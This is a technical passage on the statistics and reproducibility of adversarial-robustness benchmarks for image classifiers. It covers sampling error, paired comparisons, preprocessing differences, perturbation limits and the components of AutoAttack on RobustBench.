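If the evaluator draws n of the leaderboard's N images at random, the standard error of the difference from the full-set score is the value above multiplied by √(1 − n/N). For 512 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the factor is 0.97, which barely reduces the standard error. The factor is 0.87 for 2,500 images and zero for all 10,000.

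### Comparing two runs on the same images

The seed table shows that a gap of even 0.1 points between two AutoAttack runs on the same images would be unusual. Treating the two runs as independent samples is a common mistake. The standard error of the difference between two independent samples of 10,000 images at p = 0.6 is √2 × 0.49, or 0.69 points, so a gap of one point, or 100 images, would look like chance.

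The right calculation uses only the images on which the runs disagree, because the others cancel out. Let b be the number of images that the model classifies correctly in the first run but not in the second, and c the number it classifies correctly in the second but not in the first.

difference = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c)/n

The standard error can be derived by assigning each image the value 1 if it belongs to b, −1 if it belongs to c, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is (b − c)/n. Their squares add up to b + c, so the variance of a single value is (b + c)/n minus the square of the average, and that square is negligible when the runs nearly agree. Dividing by n gives the variance of the average, and taking the square root gives a standard error of √(b + c)/n. The corresponding test is McNemar's test.

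If b = 12, c = 8 and n = 10,000, the difference is 4/10,000, or 0.04 points, and the standard error is √20/10,000, or 0.045 points. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size, which is only 0.9 standard errors. In an exact calculation where each of the 20 disagreements is equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 occurs half the time. The formula for independent samples would have given a standard error about 15 times too large.

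The balance between b and c shows whether one run is systematically lower. The evaluator can also compare their sum with the number of disagreements expected from the seed alone. If image i survives with probability s in each run, the two runs disagree on it with probability 2s(1 − s). Summed over all images, this gives an expected number of disagreements equal to twice the variance of the total number of surviving images. The first checkpoint in the seed table has a standard deviation of 1.6 images, so two runs with different seeds should disagree on about five. The example has 20 disagreements, four times as many, but four runs give only a rough estimate of the variance, so this would not prove that the set-ups differ. The evaluator could repeat one run with a new seed and count how many images change. If only five do, the rest of the 20 disagreements probably have another cause.

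Sometimes the totals alone are enough to rule out chance. For the larger CIFAR-100 gap, b − c is 82, but nobody has published b and c separately. The gap would be within two standard errors of zero only if √(b + c) were at least 41, or at least 1,681 disagreements. AutoAttack would then have broken about 880 of the 3,770 images that survived the authors' attacks, and missed about 800 that those attacks had broken. Two strong attacks are very unlikely to disagree on that many images, so the gap almost certainly reflects a real difference between them.

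### Fifty images and two attacks

The 50-image demonstration in the RobustBench documentation ended at 52%, 7.53 points below the checkpoint's listed score of 59.53%. It used two untargeted attacks, which are weaker than the full AutoAttack, so the choice of attacks cannot explain the lower score.

The small sample can explain the gap. At p = 0.5953 and n = 50, the standard error is 6.9 points, so the gap is 1.1 standard errors. We would expect about 30 of the 50 images to survive, and 26 did in the demonstration. Roughly one random sample in six would have 26 or fewer survivors.

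The model's clean accuracy on the same 50 images is 92%, compared with 89.69% on the full test set. The sample is therefore slightly easier than average without an attack but harder than average under one. Clean accuracy cannot reliably be used to correct a robust accuracy measured on so few images.

A run of this size is useful for checking that the software works, and it can expose a gross failure, such as a model that keeps 50% accuracy when AutoAttack should reduce it to zero. It cannot confirm a leaderboard score, because even a perfect match would be compatible with a true robust accuracy anywhere from about 46% to 73%.

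### DiffPure's 512 images

Some defences are so slow that a full evaluation is impractical. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model before classification. On a V100, this increases the time per CIFAR-10 image from 0.055 to 10.56 seconds at the setting used for the main L-infinity results. AutoAttack requires many such passes per image, so Nie and colleagues attacked a fixed random sample of 512 images. They also ran AutoAttack on existing models with the same 512 images and printed the results next to RobustBench's figures. This comparison is a good test of the sampling error because those models are ordinary deterministic classifiers.

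For an ImageNet ResNet-50 from the Robustness library, a 2019 software package, the 512-image sample gave 31.06% and the leaderboard 29.22%. The gap of 1.84 points is about nine images. The standard error for the 512-image sample is √(0.2922 × 0.7078/512), or 2.01 points. The leaderboard's figure comes from its own sample of 5,000 images and has a standard error of 0.64 points. Variances add for two independent samples, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.01² + 0.64²), or 2.11 points. The gap is 0.9 standard errors, so sampling error is enough to explain it.

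Nie and colleagues say the gaps are smaller than 1.5 points for most models. This is true of 16 of the 25 models in their tables.

| Dataset and norm | Models | Gaps above 1.5 points | Average (sample minus leaderboard) | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 11 | 5 | +1.2 | +3.01 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 10 | 2 | 0.0 | +1.68 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4 | 2 | +1.6 | +2.93 |

The largest gap, from 56.17% to 59.18%, is 1.4 standard errors, so none of the 25 gaps is evidence of a fault in the evaluation. But the gaps are not independent, because images that are hard for one robust model tend to be hard for others, and a sample with too few hard images raises every model's score. For CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, ten of the eleven gaps are positive, most likely because the 512 images are somewhat easier to defend than the full set.

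An evaluator with a new model can correct for this shared error by first running several checkpoints with known full-set scores on the same sample and measuring their average shift. In the CIFAR-10 L-infinity results, subtracting the average shift of 1.2 points leaves gaps with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, roughly half the 2.1 points expected from a random sample of that size. The correction has to come from the same threat model, since the L2 results show no average shift.

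Nie and colleagues also state that the relative performance of the methods stays the same. This holds for most pairs, but two L2 models trained without extra data swap order. They score 66.44% and 66.09% on the leaderboard, and 66.41% and 67.77% on the sample. The leaderboard gap of 0.35 points is less than two images in 512, so the sample could not have determined their order.

Mixing scores from the sample with scores from the leaderboard would have caused a larger error. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 40.93%, and the best existing ResNet-50 had 37.89% on the same images, a lead of 3.04 points. Using the leaderboard's figure for the existing model, 34.96%, would have nearly doubled that lead to 5.97 points. Nie and colleagues avoided this by comparing both models on the same sample.

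### Larger samples and cheaper attacks

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) provides a more recent comparison with larger samples. It proposes a new final layer for existing robust networks and re-evaluates the original networks as a baseline. The evaluation uses APGD and Square Attack, without FAB, on a fixed subset of 2,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images. Three checkpoints near the top of the CIFAR-10 table scored 67.7%, 71.3% and 74.1%, compared with 67.73%, 70.69% and 73.71% on RobustBench. The standard error for a subset of this size is about 0.8 points at these accuracies, so sampling alone could explain the largest gap, 0.6 points. Leaving out FAB may have contributed to the two higher scores, but the gaps are too small to distinguish that effect from the choice of images.

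The ImageNet results in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* come from five validation images per class, 5,000 in total, instead of RobustBench's fixed sample. Two of the baselines, a Swin-L and a ViT-B judging by their clean accuracies, scored 58.3% and 33.0%, compared with 59.68% and 34.40% on the leaderboard. Both scores are about 1.4 points lower, which is 1.4 to 1.5 standard errors of the difference between two separate samples of 5,000. Omitting an attack would have raised the scores, so the different images are the most likely cause.

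The new final layer raised the best CIFAR-10 model's score from 74.1% to 76.4% on the same 2,500 images, a net gain of about 57 images. Under the paired formula, this gain exceeds two standard errors if the old and new versions give different results on fewer than about 810 images. The choice of images is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but an attack that works less well on the new layer could.

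Evaluators can also save time by keeping all the images and shortening the attack. For a study of how robustness varies between classes, Croce and colleagues ran only targeted APGD, with three target classes and 20 steps for each, on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Their results differed from the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average. Full AutoAttack on 512 images has a standard error of more than 2 points at a robust accuracy of 60%, so the short attack on every image was more accurate for these models. The short attack also errs only by overestimating robust accuracy, whereas a small sample can err either way. However, the short attack loses its accuracy advantage when a defence resists it but not the full attack.

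## Image preprocessing and software versions

Two evaluators can test a model on the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs and get different scores. The photographs are JPEG files of many sizes, but most ImageNet networks take a square image of fixed size, often 224 × 224 pixels. Software therefore has to decode, shrink and crop each file, and libraries do this in slightly different ways. The attack starts from the preprocessed image, so changing the library can shift robust accuracy by a few tenths of a percentage point, far more than changing the seed.

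### From the JPEG file to the model

The RobustBench documentation by Croce and colleagues gives a typical preprocessing sequence for ImageNet: resizing the image, cropping it and converting its pixels to numbers between 0 and 1. Normalisation, which shifts and rescales these numbers to suit the network, comes last.

| Step | Typical choice | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Decode | JPEG file to red, green and blue values from 0 to 255 | Approximations in the decoder, colour conversion, order of the colours |
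| Resize | Shorter side to 256 pixels, bilinear | Interpolation rule, antialiasing, library |
| Crop | Central 224 × 224 pixels | Size of the crop, rounding of its position |
| Scale | Divide by 255 | Values left between 0 and 255 |
| Normalise | Subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation for each colour | Constants, normalising twice, a perturbation limit in the wrong units |

RobustBench runs the attack after scaling and before normalisation, so the decoder and the resizing rule affect the starting image but not the maximum perturbation allowed.

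An evaluator who makes resizing part of the model and attacks the full-size photograph is using a different threat model from one who attacks the resized image. Bilinear resizing computes each new value as a weighted average of old ones, so changes of at most 4/255 before the resize are still at most 4/255 after it. The averaging also rules out some fine patterns that an attack on the resized image could use. The model's true robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as it would be if the resized image were attacked directly.

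### Decoding

A JPEG file describes small blocks of the picture as sums of wave patterns. The decoder turns the patterns back into pixels with a formula called the inverse discrete cosine transform, then converts the colours. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that some libraries use a faster version of the transform that reduces image quality, so the same file can produce different pixel values. Evaluators can choose from many decoders, and *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) compares the speed of twelve. Some decoders also return the colours in a different order. OpenCV returns blue, green, red by default, which lowers clean accuracy if the model expects red first.

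Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the choice of image library on a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues had trained against attacks of up to 4/255. Clean accuracy was 62.51% with Pillow, the usual Python image library. OpenCV and FFmpeg gave results within 0.01 points of this, while DALI, NVIDIA's data-loading library, gave 63.98%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap of about 1.5 points to DALI's decoder, but this is doubtful because RobustBench lists 64.02% for what appears to be the same checkpoint, and its standard loading code uses Pillow. Sampling error on 5,000 images is about 0.6 points, so their Pillow result looks anomalous, perhaps because of another difference in that set-up. The FFmpeg results also conflict. On 13 ordinary networks, FFmpeg matched Pillow to within 0.04 points, but a ResNet-50 that the same team trained with Pillow scored 76.43% with Pillow and 75.31%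 with FFmpeg.

*SysNoise* (2023), a larger study of the same problem, has similar results for models trained with DALI. Switching to other decoders lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 0.98 points on average and 0.98 at most, so again only DALI differed from the rest. Swin transformers, the type of network now at the top of the ImageNet leaderboard, lost only 0.11 to 0.18 points on average, but they were more sensitive than the ResNet-50 to colour conversion. Some hardware decoders output a compact video format that separates brightness from colour. Converting to such a format and back lowered the Swin models' accuracy by 0.97 to 1.21 points and the ResNet-50's by 0.09.

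### Resizing and antialiasing

Shrinking an image means computing each new pixel from several old ones. To halve an image's width and height, plain bilinear interpolation uses the two nearest old pixels along each axis, with weights of 1/2 each. Antialiasing widens the weighting function in proportion to the reduction, so each new pixel draws on four old pixels along each axis, with weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.

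The difference is largest at fine detail. If an image of a vertical white line, one pixel wide, on a black background is halved in size without antialiasing, the line has a value of about 128 out of 255. With antialiasing, the line has a value of about 96, and the pixel on one side of it has about 32 instead of 0. Both pixels differ by about 32 levels, eight times the limit of 4/255. The model usually still gives the same answer because the change is not designed to cause an error.

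In Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, antialiasing can depend on whether an image is stored as a Pillow image or as a tensor, the type of array on which networks compute. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *Resize*, bilinear resizing always applies antialiasing to Pillow images. For tensors, antialiasing was off by default until version 0.17 turned it on to match. The same line of code can therefore produce different pixels after an upgrade. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Unexpected Behavior in Inference Transforms of Pretrained Models*, a user applied a ResNet-50's preset transform to one validation image in both forms and got different results.

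The new default affects evaluators who decode straight to tensors or resize on the GPU, but not RobustBench's sample code, which resizes before it converts to a tensor. According to an older version of the documentation, PyTorch could not compute gradients through antialiased resizing of tensors, which would have prevented a gradient attack on the full-size photograph.

Getting two image libraries to produce matching output can take deliberate effort. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), a speed comparison, explicitly switches off antialiasing in its torchvision and DALI versions and uses a general geometric transformation in its Pillow version. Crop positions and rounding could still differ.

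Wang and colleagues also tested six resizing rules on the robust ResNet-50, with these clean accuracies:

| Interpolation | Pillow | OpenCV |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (copies one old pixel) | 61.46% | 61.54% |
| Bilinear | 62.52% | 62.73% |
| Bicubic (fits a curve through more pixels) | 63.07% | 62.14% |

The two bilinear results differ by 0.21 points and the two bicubic results by 0.93, so naming the interpolation rule without the library is not enough to reproduce a score. The paper's printed average for this row, 53.35%, is lower than all six results because it is their sum divided by seven instead of six.

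It is unclear whether adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to resizing. Wang and colleagues conclude that it does, because results for the ordinary ResNet-50 in this comparison varied by 5.0 points across the six rules, while those for the robust one varied by 1.6. But results for another ordinary ResNet-50 in their paper varied by only 1.3 points. *SysNoise*, however, reports larger losses from resizing after adversarial training.

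A model usually does best with the preprocessing used in its training. In one experiment in both papers, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's bilinear resizing scored 76.57% when evaluated with the same resizing and 75.35% with OpenCV's. A model trained with OpenCV's bilinear resizing scored 76.68% with OpenCV's and 75.84% with Pillow's. The checkpoint's documentation is therefore a better guide to preprocessing than a general default.

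Evaluators who keep a shrunken copy of ImageNet to save disk space add another resize. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, reduced 50 image crops from 2,047 to 255 pixels, either directly or in two to five steps. With common libraries, the number of steps changed some of a classifier's predictions. Shocher tested whether predictions stayed the same, not whether they were correct, so the results do not show how much accuracy would change.

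### Cropping and input resolution

Torchvision resizes an image differently depending on whether the target size is a single number or a pair. For a 500 × 375 photograph, a target of 256 gives 341 × 256 and keeps the proportions, while a target of (256, 256) squeezes the picture into a square. The usual central crop of 224 pixels then keeps 77% of the square's area but only 57% of the correctly proportioned picture. Both crops are 224 × 224, so the model runs on either without an error.

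RobustBench fixes the 5,000 photographs but not the preprocessing. Croce and colleagues allow each model its own resolution and crop, treating these as design choices like the network's architecture. They acknowledge that the attacker's options are then not fully comparable across models. An attack can change 150,528 values at 224 × 224 pixels and 442,368 at 384 × 384. The limit on each change stays at 4/255 for every model because the L-infinity norm restricts each value separately. An L2 limit would be harder to keep constant, since changing every value by the same amount gives a larger L2 norm when there are more values.

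Someone who re-tests an entry must use that model's preprocessing. RobustBench's evaluation function has a setting for this, which accepts either the name of a predefined preprocessing sequence or a custom sequence.

### Library versions and the MALT baselines

When Croce and colleagues added ImageNet to the benchmark, they noticed that a model's clean accuracy could change by up to 0.16 percentage points (eight images out of 5,000) depending on the versions of PyTorch and torchvision. They suspected small changes in preprocessing functions such as resizing, and required torch 1.7.1 and torchvision 0.8.2, both from December 2020. They expected the version differences to have no effect on the ranking or the general level of robustness.

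Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, ran into the same problem when they compared a new attack with AutoAttack. Their attack, MALT, runs only targeted APGD and drops the rest of AutoAttack. It also chooses its targets differently. Instead of aiming at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, it takes the top 100 and estimates how far the image would have to move to reach each one:

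estimated distance = gap between the two class scores / size of the gradient of that gap

MALT runs APGD towards the nine nearest classes. On ImageNet, it took about a fifth as long as AutoAttack because it skips AutoAttack's other attacks.

Melamed and colleagues found that even clean accuracy on ImageNet changed with the PyTorch version, so they reran AutoAttack on all five models instead of copying RobustBench's figures. Comparing their results with those in the Model Zoo shows how much the scores changed.

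| Model | Clean, Zoo | Clean, recomputed | Robust, Zoo | Robust, recomputed | Robust difference, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.92% | 79.18% | 59.56% | 59.90% | 17 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 78.20% | 58.48% | 58.88% | 20 |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem | 77.00% | 77.02% | 57.70% | 57.96% | 13 |
| Swin-B | 76.16% | 76.22% | 56.16% | 56.56% | 20 |
| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 75.90% | 76.00% | 56.14% | 56.52% | 19 |

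All ten recomputed figures are higher than the Zoo's. The Zoo lists the best known robust accuracy, so a stronger outside attack could account for a few images of the difference. Changing the seed affects about one image, which cannot explain the gaps.

MALT lowered the recomputed robust accuracies by 0.02 to 0.06 points, or one to three images. If Melamed and colleagues had compared it with the Zoo's figures, it would have looked weaker than AutoAttack on all five models. For example, Swin-L's robust accuracy under MALT was 59.84%, below the recomputed 59.90% but above the Zoo's 59.56%.

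The five models keep the same order in both robust columns, as Croce and colleagues expected, but mixing the columns can change the ranking. The table's Swin-L ranks second among ImageNet models in the Zoo, behind a different Swin-L with 59.68%, but either recomputed figure would put it first.

Melamed and colleagues attribute the change in robust accuracy to the change in clean accuracy, since images misclassified before the attack count as errors. This can explain only part of the change. When a detail of resizing changes the model's prediction, the image was probably so close to another class that an attack of 4/255 would have succeeded with either library version. For ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem, the clean totals differ by one image and the robust totals by 13. Most of those 13 are probably images that the model classifies correctly with both versions but that the attack can break with only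 one. A small gap in clean accuracy therefore does not guarantee a small gap in robust accuracy.

For CIFAR-100, Melamed and colleagues copied AutoAttack's figures from RobustBench. Their own attack, MALT, gave slightly different results from run to run, so they ran it five times on each model and kept the best result. These best runs broke zero to seven more images than AutoAttack. The best of five normally distributed results is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. If MALT's standard deviation is 1.8 images, as AutoAttack's was on the CIFAR-100 checkpoint in the seed test, picking the best run gains about two images. That could explain a lead of one image, but a lead of seven is harder to explain.

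Moving a checkpoint to other software can also change the network itself. In *SysNoise*, rounding a pooling layer's output size up instead of down lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 1.24 points, more than the average loss from changing the resizing rule.

### The unnecessary crop of ImageNet-C

RobustBench's code once preprocessed ImageNet-C images incorrectly. ImageNet-C is a version of the validation set with artificial noise, blur, fog and other damage. Croce and colleagues use the same 5,000 photographs for it, each with 15 types of damage at five levels of severity, or 375,000 pictures in total. These are already 224 × 224 pixels, but the code enlarged them to 256 × 256 and then cropped them to the central 224 × 224.

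The extra step removed 23% of each picture's area and enlarged the rest by a seventh. Enlarging smooths a picture slightly, which may soften some kinds of noise. Croce and colleagues corrected the code in May 2022, and the top two entries swapped places. Every model had received the same incorrectly processed pictures, so consistent preprocessing is not enough for a fair ranking. This leaderboard involves no attack, but an unnecessary resize before an attack would change the starting picture in the same way.

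### Normalisation and the perturbation limit

Normalisation replaces each colour value x with z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of that colour in the training images. A change of δ in x therefore changes z by δ/σ. For red in ImageNet, σ is usually 0.229, so limiting the change in x to 4/255 limits the change in z to 17.5/255.

The error is to attack z with a limit of 4/255. Converting back to pixel terms gives

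|δ| ≤ 0.229 × 4/255 ≈ 0.92/255

The usual standard deviations for green and blue, 0.224 and 0.225, give a limit of 0.90/255, less than a quarter of the intended one. RobustBench lists a clean accuracy of 64.02% and a robust accuracy of 34.96% for Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50. If accuracy fell linearly as the limit grew, it would be about 57% at 0.90/255, so the mistake would make the model look about 22 percentage points more robust than it is.

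The usual checks miss this error. Clean accuracy is correct because the model receives properly normalised images. The largest change in the attack's log is 0.01569, as expected, because it is measured in z, the normalised image. The error is visible only after converting the altered images back to pixel values, where the largest change is 0.0036.

Models in the Zoo normalise images inside the network, which avoids the problem. The code for Rice2020Overfitting, for example, takes pixel values between 0 and 1, and its first operation is to subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. The attack then works in pixel units, and the gradients pass through the normalisation automatically. Normalising the images before passing them to such a model normalises them twice, but this usually lowers clean accuracy enough to be easy to notice.

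### Why CIFAR scores are more stable

Because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 store images as uncompressed arrays and the networks take them at their original size, the usual evaluation needs no JPEG decoding, resizing or cropping. It only divides the pixel values by 255, so two evaluators start from the same numbers apart from rounding. Croce and colleagues saw no effect of library versions on the datasets other than ImageNet. Their software can optionally test whether each model's clean accuracy on 10,000 images matches the value in the published data file.

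The normalisation error can also occur on CIFAR. Rice2020Overfitting divides red values by 0.2471, so an attack that applies a limit of 8/255 to the normalised values could change an original red value by at most 1.98/255.

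## Perturbation limits and attack settings

Two AutoAttack evaluations on the same images can differ in the perturbation limit or the version of the attack. Seven rows of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity table use a limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255. The AutoAttack software offers several versions, and the standard one changed in August 2020. For most adversarially trained models, either difference shifts the score by a few tenths of a percentage point. Using a weaker attack instead of AutoAttack can raise the score by three points or more.

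### 0.031 instead of 8/255

Some papers use a limit of 0.031, apparently rounding 8/255 (0.03137). This is 7.9/255, which is 1.2% smaller. Croce and Hein tested each model at the limit used in its own paper, and RobustBench adds a note to the seven models with the smaller limit, the best known of which is TRADES. Three of the ten rows in Croce and Hein's old CIFAR-100 table also use 0.031.

A larger limit can only help the attacker, so these models would score the same or lower at 8/255. Two points on the curve of accuracy against limit are enough for a rough estimate. TRADES has an accuracy of 84.92% at a limit of zero and 53.08% at 0.031. If accuracy falls along a straight line, the extra 0.00037 costs

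(84.92 − 53.08) × 0.00037/0.031 ≈ 0.4 points

or about 38 images. The same calculation gives 0.36 to 0.49 points for five of the other six models. It would be meaningless for the seventh, whose listed accuracy depends heavily on the attack (18.50% or 7.40%). These are estimates, and the real curve may be steeper or flatter near 8/255 than on average. If it were twice as steep there, TRADES would lose nearly 0.8 points.

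Even a difference of 0.4 points is more than 20 times the standard deviation across seeds, and it can reorder the table. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* ranks 35th with 59.64% at a limit of 0.031. At 8/255, it would fall to about 59.3%, below the next entry, the 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues, which has 59.53% at that limit.

Readers can identify the limit a run used from the largest change in AutoAttack's log, which should be 0.03137 for a limit of 8/255 and 0.03100 for a limit of 0.031. Storing the altered images with whole-number colour values widens the difference, because 8/255 then allows changes of eight levels and 0.031 allows only seven.

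### How APGD chooses its step size

Plain PGD uses a fixed step size that the user has to choose. Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 iterations with seven step sizes on four robust models. Except with very small steps, the loss levelled off after a few iterations, below the values that APGD reached. APGD also produced the lowest robust accuracy on all four models.

One APGD step has two parts. Write x(k) for the altered image after k steps, η for the step size and P for the operation that moves an image back to the nearest permitted one. Under the L-infinity norm, the attack first computes

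z = P( x(k) + η × sign of the gradient )

and then mixes this move with the previous one:

x(k+1) = P( x(k) + 0.75 × (z − x(k)) + 0.25 × (x(k) − x(k−1)) )

The second term, called momentum, keeps part of the previous direction, which steadies the search while the steps are large. Under the L2 norm, the attack uses the gradient scaled to length 1 instead of the gradient's sign.

The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, so one step can carry a colour value from one end to the other. At fixed points in the run, the attack decides whether to halve it. It does so if either of these is true:

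- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last decision raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last decision, and the highest loss found has not improved since.

After 22% of the steps, the attack first decides whether to halve its step size. Each later interval between decisions is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the decisions fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack can keep its initial step size at the first decision only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. Each time it halves the step size, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. If it halves the step size at all eight decisions, the final step size is ε/128.

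APGD's schedule depends on the planned number of steps, so a 10-step run differs from the first 10 steps of a 100-step run. The shorter run first decides whether to reduce its step size after three steps, when the longer run would still be exploring with large steps. An attack description that names APGD is therefore incomplete without the number of steps.

### Cross-entropy and the difference-of-logits ratio

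A classifier's raw class scores are called logits. If z_y is the logit of the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

CE = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j)

where the sum covers all classes. Adding a constant to every logit leaves this loss unchanged, but multiplying them all by a constant does not, even though the model's answers stay the same.

Suppose a three-class model gives logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. The model's confidence in that class is 87%, and the gradient of the loss gives the attack a useful direction. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes them 500, 300 and 100. The probabilities of the wrong classes become so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

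The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, it is

DLR = −(z_y − highest logit of a wrong class) / (z₁ − z₃)

In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 before the multiplication and −200/400 = −0.5 after it. The factor cancels between the numerator and denominator, so neither the loss nor its gradient changes. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only when the model's answer is wrong. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because z₁ − z₂ would equal the numerator for every correctly classified image, which would fix the ratio at −1.

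A 2019 CIFAR-10 model from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* has a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Croce and Hein attacked it with cross-entropy PGD at three step sizes, with and without momentum, and all six attacks reduced its accuracy only to 78.94%, as did APGD with the same loss. Switching APGD to the DLR loss reduced the accuracy to 44.50%, and the current AutoAttack reduces it to 40.22%. In a separate test, dividing the logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy loss made PGD much more effective.

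### Nine target classes, FAB and Square Attack

The attacks so far are untargeted, which means that any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack aims at one wrong class t. AutoAttack's targeted APGD uses this loss, as given by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is more?*, a 2025 study of AutoAttack's components:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

Averaging the third- and fourth-highest logits prevents the ratio from getting stuck at −1 when t is the third-highest class. The formula needs at least four classes. AutoAttack runs the attack once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

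FAB searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and the attack succeeds if that change fits within ε. At each step, it treats the logits as linear near the current image and estimates the distance to the boundary with another class, using the same formula as MALT. It then moves towards this boundary, with a pull back towards the original image, and keeps the closest misclassified image it finds. The targeted version does this for nine wrong classes in turn.

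Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a random square of the image, queries the model for its class scores, and keeps the change if the scores move closer to a misclassification. The squares cover 80% of the image at first and shrink on a fixed schedule. Croce and Hein keep a schedule designed for 10,000 queries but stop after 5,000, so the attack never reaches the smallest planned squares.

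In Croce and Hein's first tests on 33 models, each attack sometimes did far worse than the best of the other three. The largest shortfalls were 85 percentage points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 11 for APGD with the DLR loss.

### What the name AutoAttack can refer to

Croce and Hein changed the standard attack in August 2020 to make it faster and more accurate, and the software also has other versions.

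| Version | APGD | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2020 | Cross-entropy and DLR, untargeted, 5 restarts each | Untargeted, 5 restarts | 5,000 queries |
| "standard" | Cross-entropy, one run; DLR with 9 target classes | 9 target classes | 5,000 queries |
| "plus" | Cross-entropy and DLR, 5 restarts each; DLR with 9 target classes | Untargeted, 5 restarts; 9 target classes | 5,000 queries |
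| "rand" | Cross-entropy and DLR, untargeted, one run each | None | None |
| "custom" | User's choice | User's choice | User's choice |

A restart repeats the attack from a new random point, and an image counts as an error if any attempt succeeds. The "plus" version contains every attack in the standard one, so its result should be no higher, apart from random variation. The "rand" version is for models with random components. It averages 20 gradients at each step because a single gradient may be unrepresentative. On a deterministic model, the averaging has no benefit, and the version tends to overstate robustness because it lacks FAB, Square Attack and the targeted attacks. It has also had a coding fault. The label "custom" identifies an attack only if the log also lists the attack's components and their settings.

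The August 2020 change makes older papers hard to compare with the leaderboard, because "AutoAttack" in a paper from that spring refers to a different version of the attack. Croce and Hein published results from both versions for 24 CIFAR-10 models at limits of 8/255 or 0.031. Robust accuracy under the new version was lower for 21 models, the same for one and up to 0.51 points higher for two. The median change was a drop of 0.24 points, or 24 images. Five models fell by 1.6 to 2.1 points, and plain PGD had overestimated the robust accuracy of all five by more than 20 points.

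The old version had also missed errors in a 2019 model by Alayrac and colleagues. It gave a robust accuracy of 56.92%, while the model's developers had reported 56.30% using an attack that required more computation. The new version gave 56.03%.

Reimplemented attacks can also differ from the originals. Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, has its own version of AutoAttack, which is set to ten classes by default. The documentation gives the default perturbation limit as 8/255 in one line and 0.3 in another. When run separately, the library's FAB defaults to 10 steps, while Croce and Hein used 100. The library's Square Attack compresses the schedule for shrinking the squares to fit the number of queries, so they shrink faster than in the original.

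In the Torchattacks source code, targeted APGD also defaults to 10 steps and targets every wrong class. On CIFAR-10 that means nine classes, as in the original. On CIFAR-100, entering the correct number of classes gives 99 targets instead of nine, so the attack covers more classes than the leaderboard's but runs a tenth of the steps on each. Anyone who combines these separate attacks should set the values explicitly before calling the result AutoAttack, and users of the library's ready-made AutoAttack should check which values it passes to each attack.

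### Which components change the score

Melis and colleagues built a version of AutoAttack with components they could switch on and off. They tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images. Three were ordinary robust models from RobustBench, and the fourth was a sparse ResNet-18 whose defence hides useful gradients from the attacker. The table shows L-infinity results at 8/255 for one ordinary model and the ResNet-18, with the published success rates converted to robust accuracy.

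| Attacks run | WideResNet-28-10 | Total time | Sparse ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 73 s | 34.4% |
| + targeted APGD | 67.8% | 556 s | 23.3% |
| + targeted FAB | 67.8% | 1,257 s | 23.3% |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% | 2,452 s | 13.7% |

The leaderboard lists 67.31% for the WideResNet, so the sample gives a realistic score. FAB and Square Attack took more than three-quarters of the time and found no further errors. Square Attack is slow because it uses its full 5,000 queries on every image that survives. With 67.8% of the images surviving, it averages 3,390 queries per test image, almost exactly the 3,393 that Melis and colleagues measured.

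At least one of the same two attacks, Square Attack, was essential for the sparse ResNet-18. It lowered the accuracy by nearly ten points after all the gradient attacks had finished. An evaluator cannot know in advance whether a model will need Square Attack, and dropping it to save time also means losing AutoAttack's warning about misleading gradients, which depends on Square Attack's result.

Melis and colleagues also switched random starting points and gradient averaging on and off. For the three ordinary models, the final totals changed by at most two images in 1,000. For the sparse ResNet-18, they changed by up to five, and by 14 when APGD with cross-entropy was the only attack. The study used too few images to detect an effect of 0.05 points, but its results make it unlikely that either setting explains a gap of a full point on an ordinary robust model.

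### Step size and number of steps in PGD

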